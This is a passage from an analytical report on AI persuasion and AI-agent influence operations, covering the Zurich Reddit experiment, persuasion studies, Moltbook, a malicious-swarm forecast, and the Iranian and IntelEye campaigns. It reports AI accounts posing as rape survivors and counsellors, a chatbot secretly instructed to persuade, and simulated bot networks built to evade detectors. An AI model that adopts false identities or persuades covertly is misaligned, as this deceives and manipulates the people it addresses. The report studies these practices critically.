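Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first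 person. This category is broad and includes claims to be a lawyer as well as claims to be a survivor. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked.

### A person approved every comment

Software selected the posts, profiled some of their authors, wrote candidate replies and chose among them. But the researchers called the accounts "semi-automated" and told the forum's moderators that "we manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They later said that a researcher had also posted each comment. The researcher was therefore an approver on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The work was divided much as it is for the invented nurse "Marta", where a model drafts and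 a campaigner approves, except that here the software also found the discussions.

The accounts also did little debating. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so an account nearly always commented only once in a discussion. The archive may be missing some follow-up replies, as it has about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder's total.

The review also means that a person let the false identities through. In their defence, the researchers said that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a magazine report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The reviewer either overlooked that comment or considered it harmless, and either would suggest that the review was a weak safeguard.

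### Three to six times as persuasive?

The draft gives these results for the 478 posts that the researchers analysed:

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization version | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic version | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned version | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Random assignment makes the comparison among the three AI versions fair. The comparison provides no evidence that profiling people helped. However, with about 160 posts per version, the difference between the top two rows has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

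The comparison with humans was not randomised. The 3% is the rate for all direct replies by users, presumably including one-line objections and comments nobody read. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, and the median length was 226 words. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some posts to capable people told to write the most persuasive reply they could.

To strengthen the comparison, the researchers checked whether the AI comments had succeeded merely by arriving early, and the result held after they allowed for timing. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalization version did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had previously earned at least 30 deltas. This is the best evidence in the draft, since regular users know what works on the forum. But regulars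 choose which discussions to join, and may choose ones they feel strongly about over ones they could win. The software also skipped posts about recent events, and the draft does not establish that the human comments came from a similar mix of posts.

The reported success rate also leaves out 583 of the 1,061 posts the team commented on, because they were later deleted. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the rate. By The Decoder's count, the accounts received 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is nearly three times the human rate rather than six. This comparison is rough, because the total may include comments hidden by shadow bans, and the human rate might also fall if it included deleted posts.

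The AI took on false identities to suit the discussion, such as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor, which an honest commenter cannot do. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from lying, which human trolls also do. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. A comment that depends on an invented experience is closer to manipulation. The archive does not record which version wrote which comment, so outsiders cannot work out how much the invented experiences contributed.

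Even a fair comparison of deltas would not show how far opinions moved. In the draft's example, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awarded a delta for "considering factors that I previously ignored", but may still have favoured the policy. People who post on the forum have also already accepted that their view may be flawed, which is rarely true of someone scrolling past a political argument. The researchers measured the response of the person who started the discussion, not the responses of the many others who read it, and they did not ask anyone a month later what they thought.

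The researchers eventually decided not to publish, so the study never went through peer review, and nobody outside the team can recalculate the rates for each version. The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment, but the draft does not show that AI was several times as persuasive as people who were trying equally hard.

### The dispute over consent

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators informed the forum's users on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected to the impersonation and to the profiling of people without their consent. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, they also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" authorised by the ethics commission to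 personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also printed the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent".

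The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that people behave differently when they know somebody may be trying to persuade them, and that malicious operators would not warn anyone. They also said that they had chosen a setting where people ask for counterarguments, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

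The university described the committee's role differently, telling 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the team did not follow it. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to oppose publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. According to Swissinfo, it also said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September and begun the study only afterwards. It promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities before such experiments.

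The argument for secrecy has some merit, because warning users beforehand would have changed what the experiment measured. But it does not explain why the team could not have asked the moderators, except that they would probably have refused. The secrecy was also less useful than the researchers claimed, because the experiment lacked the randomised comparison with humans that would have supported their main finding.

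### A fairer contest between AI and people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with paid participants who had agreed to take part. They randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and measured their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved people by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved them by about 8, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5.

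In a separate test, people could give a charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the 7 pence that canvassers added. So the Zurich draft's central claim, that AI can out-argue people, now has much better support than the draft provided. The AI's effect on opinions, however, was less than double that of the debaters or the canvassers.

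The experiment also suggests that the AI had an advantage because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

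Most of the effect faded among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A delta awarded within hours of a comment doesn't measure whether persuasion lasts.

### When the argument is covert

People rarely have a 15-minute conversation with someone who is trying to persuade them, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. Some had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an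 ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum. On that measure, the covert version produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

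During the eight weeks of covert treatment, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Participants averaged two or three such conversations, with a median of 54 words about basic income in each, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. The estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

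The tenfold difference may also shrink with time, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect at the end of eight weeks. In their side experiment about attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect after three weeks.

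### From a conversation to a feed

Neither experiment tested accounts on a social network. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention money or work, but a bot on a social network can search for people who are already discussing its subject, as the Zurich team's software did. Keeping their attention is harder for the bot. The participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to talk, and the people on r/changemyview had asked for arguments, whereas somebody scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's reply or block the account. A 300-word message full of facts is easy to skip, and at the length of an ordinary reply the AI lost its advantage over good debaters. Matching good debaters would still be valuable to an operator, because a program can write to thousands of people at once.

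The 21-point shift therefore cannot be applied to everyone who sees a bot's post. If a network of bots drew 1% of a platform's users into a conversation as effective as the one in the experiment, the average shift across the platform would be about 0.2 points, before any of it faded. Most bots do much less than hold such conversations, and even the paid Russian writers of 2016 had no detectable effect on the people whose feeds contained their posts.

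The effect of bots on social media could also be larger than the small covert effect. Participants in that experiment heard from one assistant, which they knew was a machine. A network of bots can pose as many separate people and make an opinion look popular, and neither experiment measured how onlookers respond to that. A direct test would put disguised accounts in front of real users, which is what caused the outcry on Reddit. Researchers could instead ask a community to agree in advance that some accounts might be bots, without revealing which ones. One r/changemyview moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand.

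## Moltbook: how much of an AI-only social network was human

On Moltbook, people were suspected of posing as AI agents, whereas operators who place agents on ordinary platforms usually try to pass them off as people. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026 as a "social network for AI agents", according to DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026). It resembles Reddit, with communities called "submolts". People could read the site, but it had no button for them to post.

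Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, inventing a secret language and founding Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. Huamani (2026) covered the site for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans", but noted that some people seemed to be posing as AI. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that the agents were "self-organizing". If Musk and Karpathy were right, these accounts were far more autonomous than earlier bots, whose operators had chosen the aims.

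### How an agent joined and who instructed it

The typical Moltbook agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and messaging apps. According to Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, an owner connected an agent by sending it a link to a file of instructions, called a skill. The agent registered itself and sent back a link, and the owner confirmed ownership with a tweet. The skill also told the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs at intervals. Every four hours or more, the agent would download a second file from Moltbook and follow it. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), describes this as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post.

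If the owner then left the agent alone, the model wrote the posts, chose what to answer and replied, while the schedule determined when it visited. But the owner could influence all of this through standing instructions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints the rules for one cautious agent, which was to avoid strong opinions, prefer commenting to starting threads and do nothing when in doubt.

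Owners could also intervene at any time. The copy of the skill in ClawHub's *Moltbook* says, "Your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook", and tells the agent not to wait for the next heartbeat. The blog post *Best Of Moltbook* pointed out that owners' requests could range from "Post about whatever you want" to a finished text to publish word for word.

The site's operator also influenced what agents did, because they kept downloading its instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of these instructions with activity on the site. Around 1 March, a new version told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Other causes may have contributed, but the new instruction is a plausible explanation for the sudden drop because it reached so many agents at once.

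### What the exposed database revealed

At the end of January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could post under any agent's name. The security company Wiz, which had found the same flaw independently, added in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

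The ratio is less informative about the posts, because most registered agents probably never wrote any. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 121,000 accounts that had posted by 9 March. Of the 106,916 owners' X accounts they could identify, nearly all were linked to exactly one agent, and they concluded from this that there were no bot farms. That doesn't follow, because Moltbook's rules allowed only one agent per X account. Anyone who wanted 50 agents had a reason to open 50 X accounts, and 71% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography.

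The flaw showed that people could pose as agents, but not how often they did. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of activity, states that its data cannot distinguish an autonomous agent from one that a person directs or operates.

### Reading the gaps between posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts their owners prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas an owner may ask for three posts in an evening and then forget about the agent until the next day. Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between each account's posts.

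Suppose two accounts each post five times in 20 hours, so that both have four gaps with a mean of 5 hours:

- The regular account has gaps of 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 6.5 hours. The squared differences from the mean add up to 3. Dividing by 3 (the number of gaps minus one) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1 hour, so the CoV is 1/5, or 0.2.
- The irregular account has gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours. The squared differences add up to 192, the standard deviation is √(192/3), or 8 hours, and the CoV is 8/5, or 1.6.

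Li read a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. The calculation used only posts, because an agent's comments may be reactions to what others write. It covered the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the site's first two weeks:

| Timing | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
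| Mixed | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1 to 2 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Above 2 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts that posted often enough to classify were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence. But 82% of the 55,932 accounts in the data had posted too rarely to classify, so the method identified human influence in about 10% of all accounts and autonomy in about 3%.

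### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, the CoV of its gaps is about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li would call mixed. Li would call it autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its checks, although no person is involved in either case.

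According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook also changed the schedule during the two weeks, shortening the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed both instructions exactly would have long gaps followed by short ones, and so look less regular.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of comments as well as posts from the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their data. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they found 99 irregular. Yet these accounts were plainly automated. The busiest had produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Software that works in bursts and then pauses has very irregular timing.

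Regular timing is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of who chose the content. An owner can instruct an agent to praise a cryptocurrency every four hours, and the account will have a CoV close to zero. This may have happened in Li's data, where one group of posts attributed mainly to autonomous accounts was about minting a token called CLAW. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated commands for minting tokens made up 64% of the posts in the site's largest community, presumably from accounts that people set up to make money.

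The timing of comments across accounts gives better evidence of human control. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one operator, though their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which may point to several operators. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. A person with a script can be behind thousands of posts, even though, as *Best Of Moltbook* points out, people could not have typed everything on the site.

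### What the shutdown could confirm

Li had no ground truth, so the main check on the method came from a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the discovery of the exposed database, which Li dates to 31 January. It reopened on 3 February with every agent's login reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that owners who were actively prompting their agents would reconnect first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% "overall", but the paper's figure for all classified accounts is 54.8%, so the difference is smaller than Li's comparison suggests, though still large.

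A quick return shows that an owner was paying attention to the site, but the owner may still have left the content of the posts to the agent. The shutdown also left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. Li removed gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for this one. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during a 44-hour shutdown, would have a CoV just above 1, so the method would class it as human-influenced. Accounts that joined after the reopening would not have this gap. If most of the early returners were older accounts, the shutdown itself may have made them look irregular.

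The paper also contradicts itself about which accounts returned first. According to one passage, accounts under human influence did. According to another, heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners, which raised the share of autonomous accounts from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% after it.

The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The four busiest commenters posted 101 comments on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

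Two other checks did not support timing as a measure of human involvement. Accounts with irregular timing were no more likely than others to use promotional language, and their owners' X profiles were not noticeably different. Li takes this to mean that the signals measure different aspects of human involvement, but it could equally mean that timing does not measure human involvement very well.

### Where the viral posts came from

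For each of six topics that had made headlines, Li used software to search for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. Li counted a topic as human-seeded if the timing of the first account found using its keywords had a CoV above 1, or if the topic was less than half as common after the shutdown as before. Topics that the site's own instructions had suggested went into a separate category.

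| Topic | First author's timing | Times rarer after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2 | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9 | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6 | Unclear |

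Li stresses that none of the topics began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the accounts that started them had a known timing pattern. Since 15.3% of classified accounts were regular, four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴, or 51%).

The decline after the shutdown is not much better evidence. Li recognises that agents had picked up the phrase "my human" from Moltbook's instructions, yet its use fell more than that of three of the four topics in the human-seeded category. So a topic could fade even if people hadn't planted it. The mix of accounts had also changed, with more promotion and less casual chat.

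Keywords such as "awareness" and "existence" are also so broad that the first post to match them may not be the source of what later went viral. The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an "untrained system", but the language models behind these agents can easily write such a post.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, identified stronger evidence of human involvement. According to Li, Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This casts doubt on those screenshots, but not on the thousands of other posts about consciousness.

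Bots could have written Moltbook's posts about machine consciousness without being conscious or having a human write for them. Willison told the New York Times that one bot would wonder whether it was conscious and others would reply, playing out science fiction from their training text. The site's instructions had also encouraged agents to discuss "AI/agent life".

### Many comments, little conversation

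Li's data show little of the back-and-forth expected if agents were forming communities. Of the comments, 93.8% replied directly to a post and only 6.2% to another comment. Commenting on a post created a link from the commenter to the poster, and only 1.09% of the 68,207 links were reciprocated, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. These figures describe the whole site, not just the accounts with regular timing, and they come from a sample of only 11.6% of the comments, which favoured busy discussions.

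Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found much the same. Reciprocity was 3.3%, and 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. In 85.6% of threads, no comment received a reply, though this figure may be slightly too high because their software could not always retrieve deeply nested comments. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes agents that broadcast more than they interact, and an apparent culture that is often loosely connected posts in a shared style.

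The instructions may explain part of this. Until about 1 March, the heartbeat file did not tell agents to check their own posts for replies. The new version made that the first priority, but over the next four days agents took part in their own threads no more often than before. Because the test was so short, it is still unclear whether the agents were unable to hold a conversation or had received poor instructions.

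### A few prolific accounts

By spring, a small group of accounts was producing most of the content. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, collected 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts between 19 April and 3 May. The most active tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts. One account posted 6,384 times in those 15 days, or about once every 3.4 minutes.

Cha and Kim also looked for posts that spoke for AI agents as a group, such as claims that "we agents" face a common threat and deserve certain rights. Only 26 of the 227 authors in this part of the study made such claims, and two of them wrote 44% of the claims. Someone who read the posts without counting their authors might have concluded that many agents were developing a shared identity. The counts are uncertain, because one language model identified the claims and a second confirmed only 19 of 50.

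The study did not verify that the accounts were non-human. Cha and Kim acknowledge that the pattern could also arise if the prompts of a few busy accounts encouraged such language. Two owners with strong views on AI rights could then be responsible for nearly half of the apparent movement.

### A network without human posters

Chirper.ai, an older site resembling X, avoids much of this uncertainty because all its users are AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory, a prompt describing their personality. The software then repeatedly prompted each agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent. People set the starting point and the available actions but did not intervene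 in individual choices.

Over time, the agents' posts resembled their backstories less. Agents that followed one another also became more alike, including those that had never had a backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. These changes are better evidence of unscripted behaviour than anything from Moltbook, though trending topics or changes to the underlying models might also have made agents more similar. Whatever the cause, a change in what an agent writes does not show that it holds beliefs.

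The agents on Chirper.ai also produced hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Hostile posts on Moltbook could therefore have appeared without a person dictating them, so their content is weaker evidence that a human wrote them.

Reciprocity on Chirper.ai was comparable to that in human networks, so low reciprocity is not inevitable among AI agents. The comparison with Moltbook is loose, however, because Hashemi and Macy measured who followed whom, while the Moltbook studies measured who commented on whose posts. Following was also a standard action on Chirper.ai, whereas Moltbook at first told its agents that it should be "RARE".

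## The AI-agent campaigns reported in 2026

Moltbook and Chirper.ai openly described their users as machines, but an influence operation would place agents among people and hide what they are. In 2026 the journal Science published a forecast of how such agents could harm democracy. That September, US officials told The New York Times that operators in Iran, China and Israel had already used agents for every stage of a campaign. The officials also called the campaigns crude. Other sources have described only two of them in any detail, and in those descriptions both look less autonomous than the officials said.

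### What the swarm forecast rests on

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, their own version of the Science article, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- each agent keeps a lasting identity and a memory
- the agents pursue shared goals but vary what they write
- they adapt as people and platforms respond
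- they need very little human oversight
- they can work on several platforms

The Clemson network of 2024 would not qualify, since its accounts never reacted when somebody answered them.

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map who follows whom, find receptive communities and stay in them for long periods. One harm they describe is false consensus. Suppose 12 agents join a neighbourhood forum posing as residents, and each gives a different reason for opposing a bus lane. A reader who takes them for 12 independent neighbours may conclude that the whole area opposes the lane, even if none of the arguments is convincing.

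There is better evidence for the components of a swarm than for a complete swarm. In laboratory studies, people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people, and conversations with language models shifted firmly held beliefs. The examples from outside the laboratory are deepfakes in the 2024 elections, fabricated news outlets, and a network of pro-Russian websites apparently meant to get into AI models' training data. None of these is a swarm as the article defines it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call the routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments behave.

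The Internet Research Agency has been cited as an example of the limits of human labour that AI can overcome. But a shortage of posts does not seem to have been the agency's main problem. The people most exposed to it already had about 140 of its posts a day in their feeds, and they were mostly strong Republicans. AI agents would do better only if they reached people who did not already agree with what they posted.

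Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments, each comparing two versions of a message, and spread the more successful ones. This would take a very large audience. Suppose 1% of viewers respond to one version and 2% to the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an operator needs about 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01², or roughly 2,300 views of each version. At 36 views per post, about what the Clemson network got, one comparison would take nearly 130 posts. A million comparisons would take 4.6 billion views. The experiments would also measure which message attracts more responses, which may not be the one that changes more minds.

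### A laboratory network of 1,000 bots

Part of the forecast is that agents will escape detection by behaving like a human community. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. Earlier simulated bots wrote convincingly, but many had few or no connections to other accounts, so detectors that examine the network could identify them. Bu and colleagues trained a language model on the connections among real Twitter users, then used it to choose which of 1,000 simulated bots should follow one another and how they should interact. The bots were an average of 4.77 steps apart in the resulting network, close to the 4.7 an earlier study measured on Facebook.

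The researchers then mixed the 1,000 bots with 1,000 human accounts from an existing Twitter collection and ran ten detectors on them. The detectors classified between 51% and 77% of the accounts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors probably occurred because the detectors had been trained on a different collection, and Hays and colleagues had found that detectors often fail on collections they weren't trained on. A further test gives better evidence that the network mattered. When Bu and colleagues removed the two components that made the network realistic, the accuracy of three network-based detectors rose from 71–74% to 86–88%.

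Bu and colleagues conclude that detection is harder but still feasible. Their conclusion holds for a collection in which half the accounts are bots. If only 5% of accounts were bots, and a detector misclassified 28% of bots and 28% of people, 88% of the accounts it flagged as bots would belong to people.

The bots ran only in simulation, so nobody tested whether real people would follow them, whether a platform would notice how the accounts signed in, or whether their posts would influence readers. Olejnik, whose experiment with eight political characters left out several of these tasks, has since run autonomous campaigns, also in simulation.

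### The Iranian network in two descriptions

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) appeared in The New York Times on 18 September and relied on unnamed US officials and security researchers. According to these sources, the operators built agents on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled everything from opening accounts to coordinating their messages.

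In a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says open models matter because operators can run them on their own computers, where no company can shut them off. It follows that no company can monitor the operators' requests either. Anthropic used such monitoring to discover the commercial service it reported in 2025.

The reporting contains little about the Chinese campaign and more about the Iranian one, which the officials considered especially concerning. The details of the Iranian campaign can be compared with Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August. Meta had removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran were using to address Americans.

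The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same network. In both, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Frenkel and colleagues report nearly 80,000 followers, and Meta reports about 79,400. The newspaper's sources said the accounts were active in the first half of 2026, the period most of Meta's report covers. The officials may have known of other accounts on X or TikTok, but the newspaper's follower count matches that of the Instagram accounts alone.

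The officials and Meta gave different accounts of how autonomous the campaign was. The officials said that agents created the accounts. Meta attributed the invented identities, the tagging and the posts to "operators", wrote that AI had generated some of the content, and did not mention agents opening accounts. The officials may still be right, because Meta sees what happens on its platforms and may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is operating the browser, while intelligence agencies may have had access to the operators' own systems. But nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders check. Even if the officials are right, a person could open 35 accounts in a day or two, so agents would have saved little work at this scale.

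Frenkel and colleagues also quoted Meta as saying that automated systems could now produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". In Meta's report the sentence continues "per unit of output", which changes its meaning. If one employee supervises software that writes 10,000 comments a day, each comment involves very little human intervention, but the employee may still choose every target and message.

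The sentence in Meta's report also follows an Israeli example, not the Iranian network. Meta had removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts run by a commercial operation that probably worked for several clients. People set up brands that posed as local news sources or activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Automated accounts then used AI to write comments that fitted each post and made the brands look popular. The operators and their clients presumably chose the countries and causes. This may be one of the two Israeli campaigns in the newspaper, but Meta named neither the company nor its clients.

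In the same report, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors". This is consistent with the newspaper's account if the agent campaigns were few and small, but harder to reconcile with the impression that autonomous campaigns had become common.

The Iranian Instagram accounts had an average of at least 2,500 followers each, compared with 24 in the Clemson network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reported that the operators had asked prominent politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, without success. Meta described the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". Axios did not find the tactics especially novel, though the newspaper had called the campaigns the first of their kind.

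### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware firm blacklisted by the United States, founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye in 2023. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that IntelEye's AI agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's coming election and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

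Maor Sellek, one of the founders, gave the newspaper a different version, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful.

The disagreement about where the accounts came from matters because agents opening accounts was supposedly one of the things that made these campaigns new. If Sellek is right, IntelEye bought its accounts, as did customers of the markets that Assenmacher and colleagues surveyed in 2017. The official may have used "created" loosely for agents that added names and pictures to purchased accounts. Nobody has published records that would settle the question.

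| Task | Iranian network | IntelEye |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Agents, according to US officials; Meta does not say | Agents, according to a US official; bought, according to Sellek |
| Writing | Agents, according to the officials; AI made some content, according to Meta | Agents |
| Timing | Not reported | Probably agents |
| Choosing targets | Operators, according to Meta | Unclear who chose the election as the subject or picked the posts |
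| Replying | Comments, apparently by agents according to the officials | Agents |
| Changing the plan | Not reported | Not reported |

The most important gap is in the last row. Schroeder and colleagues' definition requires a swarm to adapt as people respond, but no public evidence shows that either set of agents changed its approach after a failure.

Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The posts for and against Netanyahu fit this explanation, since a company testing software would not need to favour a side. They would also fit an attempt to build up accounts for later use or to stir up argument. Sellek's claim would be stronger if IntelEye had written a test plan beforehand or promptly reported the results to the platforms, and weaker if it had a contract with a political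 client.

Even if the work was research, the accounts addressed real people discussing an election. The University of Zurich team had at least limited itself to a forum where people ask for counterarguments, and said a person had reviewed every comment, whereas Sellek described handing control to the agents.

Sellek's remark that the agents had little success also deserves some caution, because a company accused of manipulating an election has a reason to play down its effect, and Sellek gave no figures for views or replies. But a firm that sells AI services gains nothing by admitting that nine-tenths of its accounts were useless.

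### Bots that only add views

Some officials had worried that AI agents would target voters in the US midterm elections in November. Two of the Russian campaigns that researchers reported in the weeks before the elections used much simpler bots.

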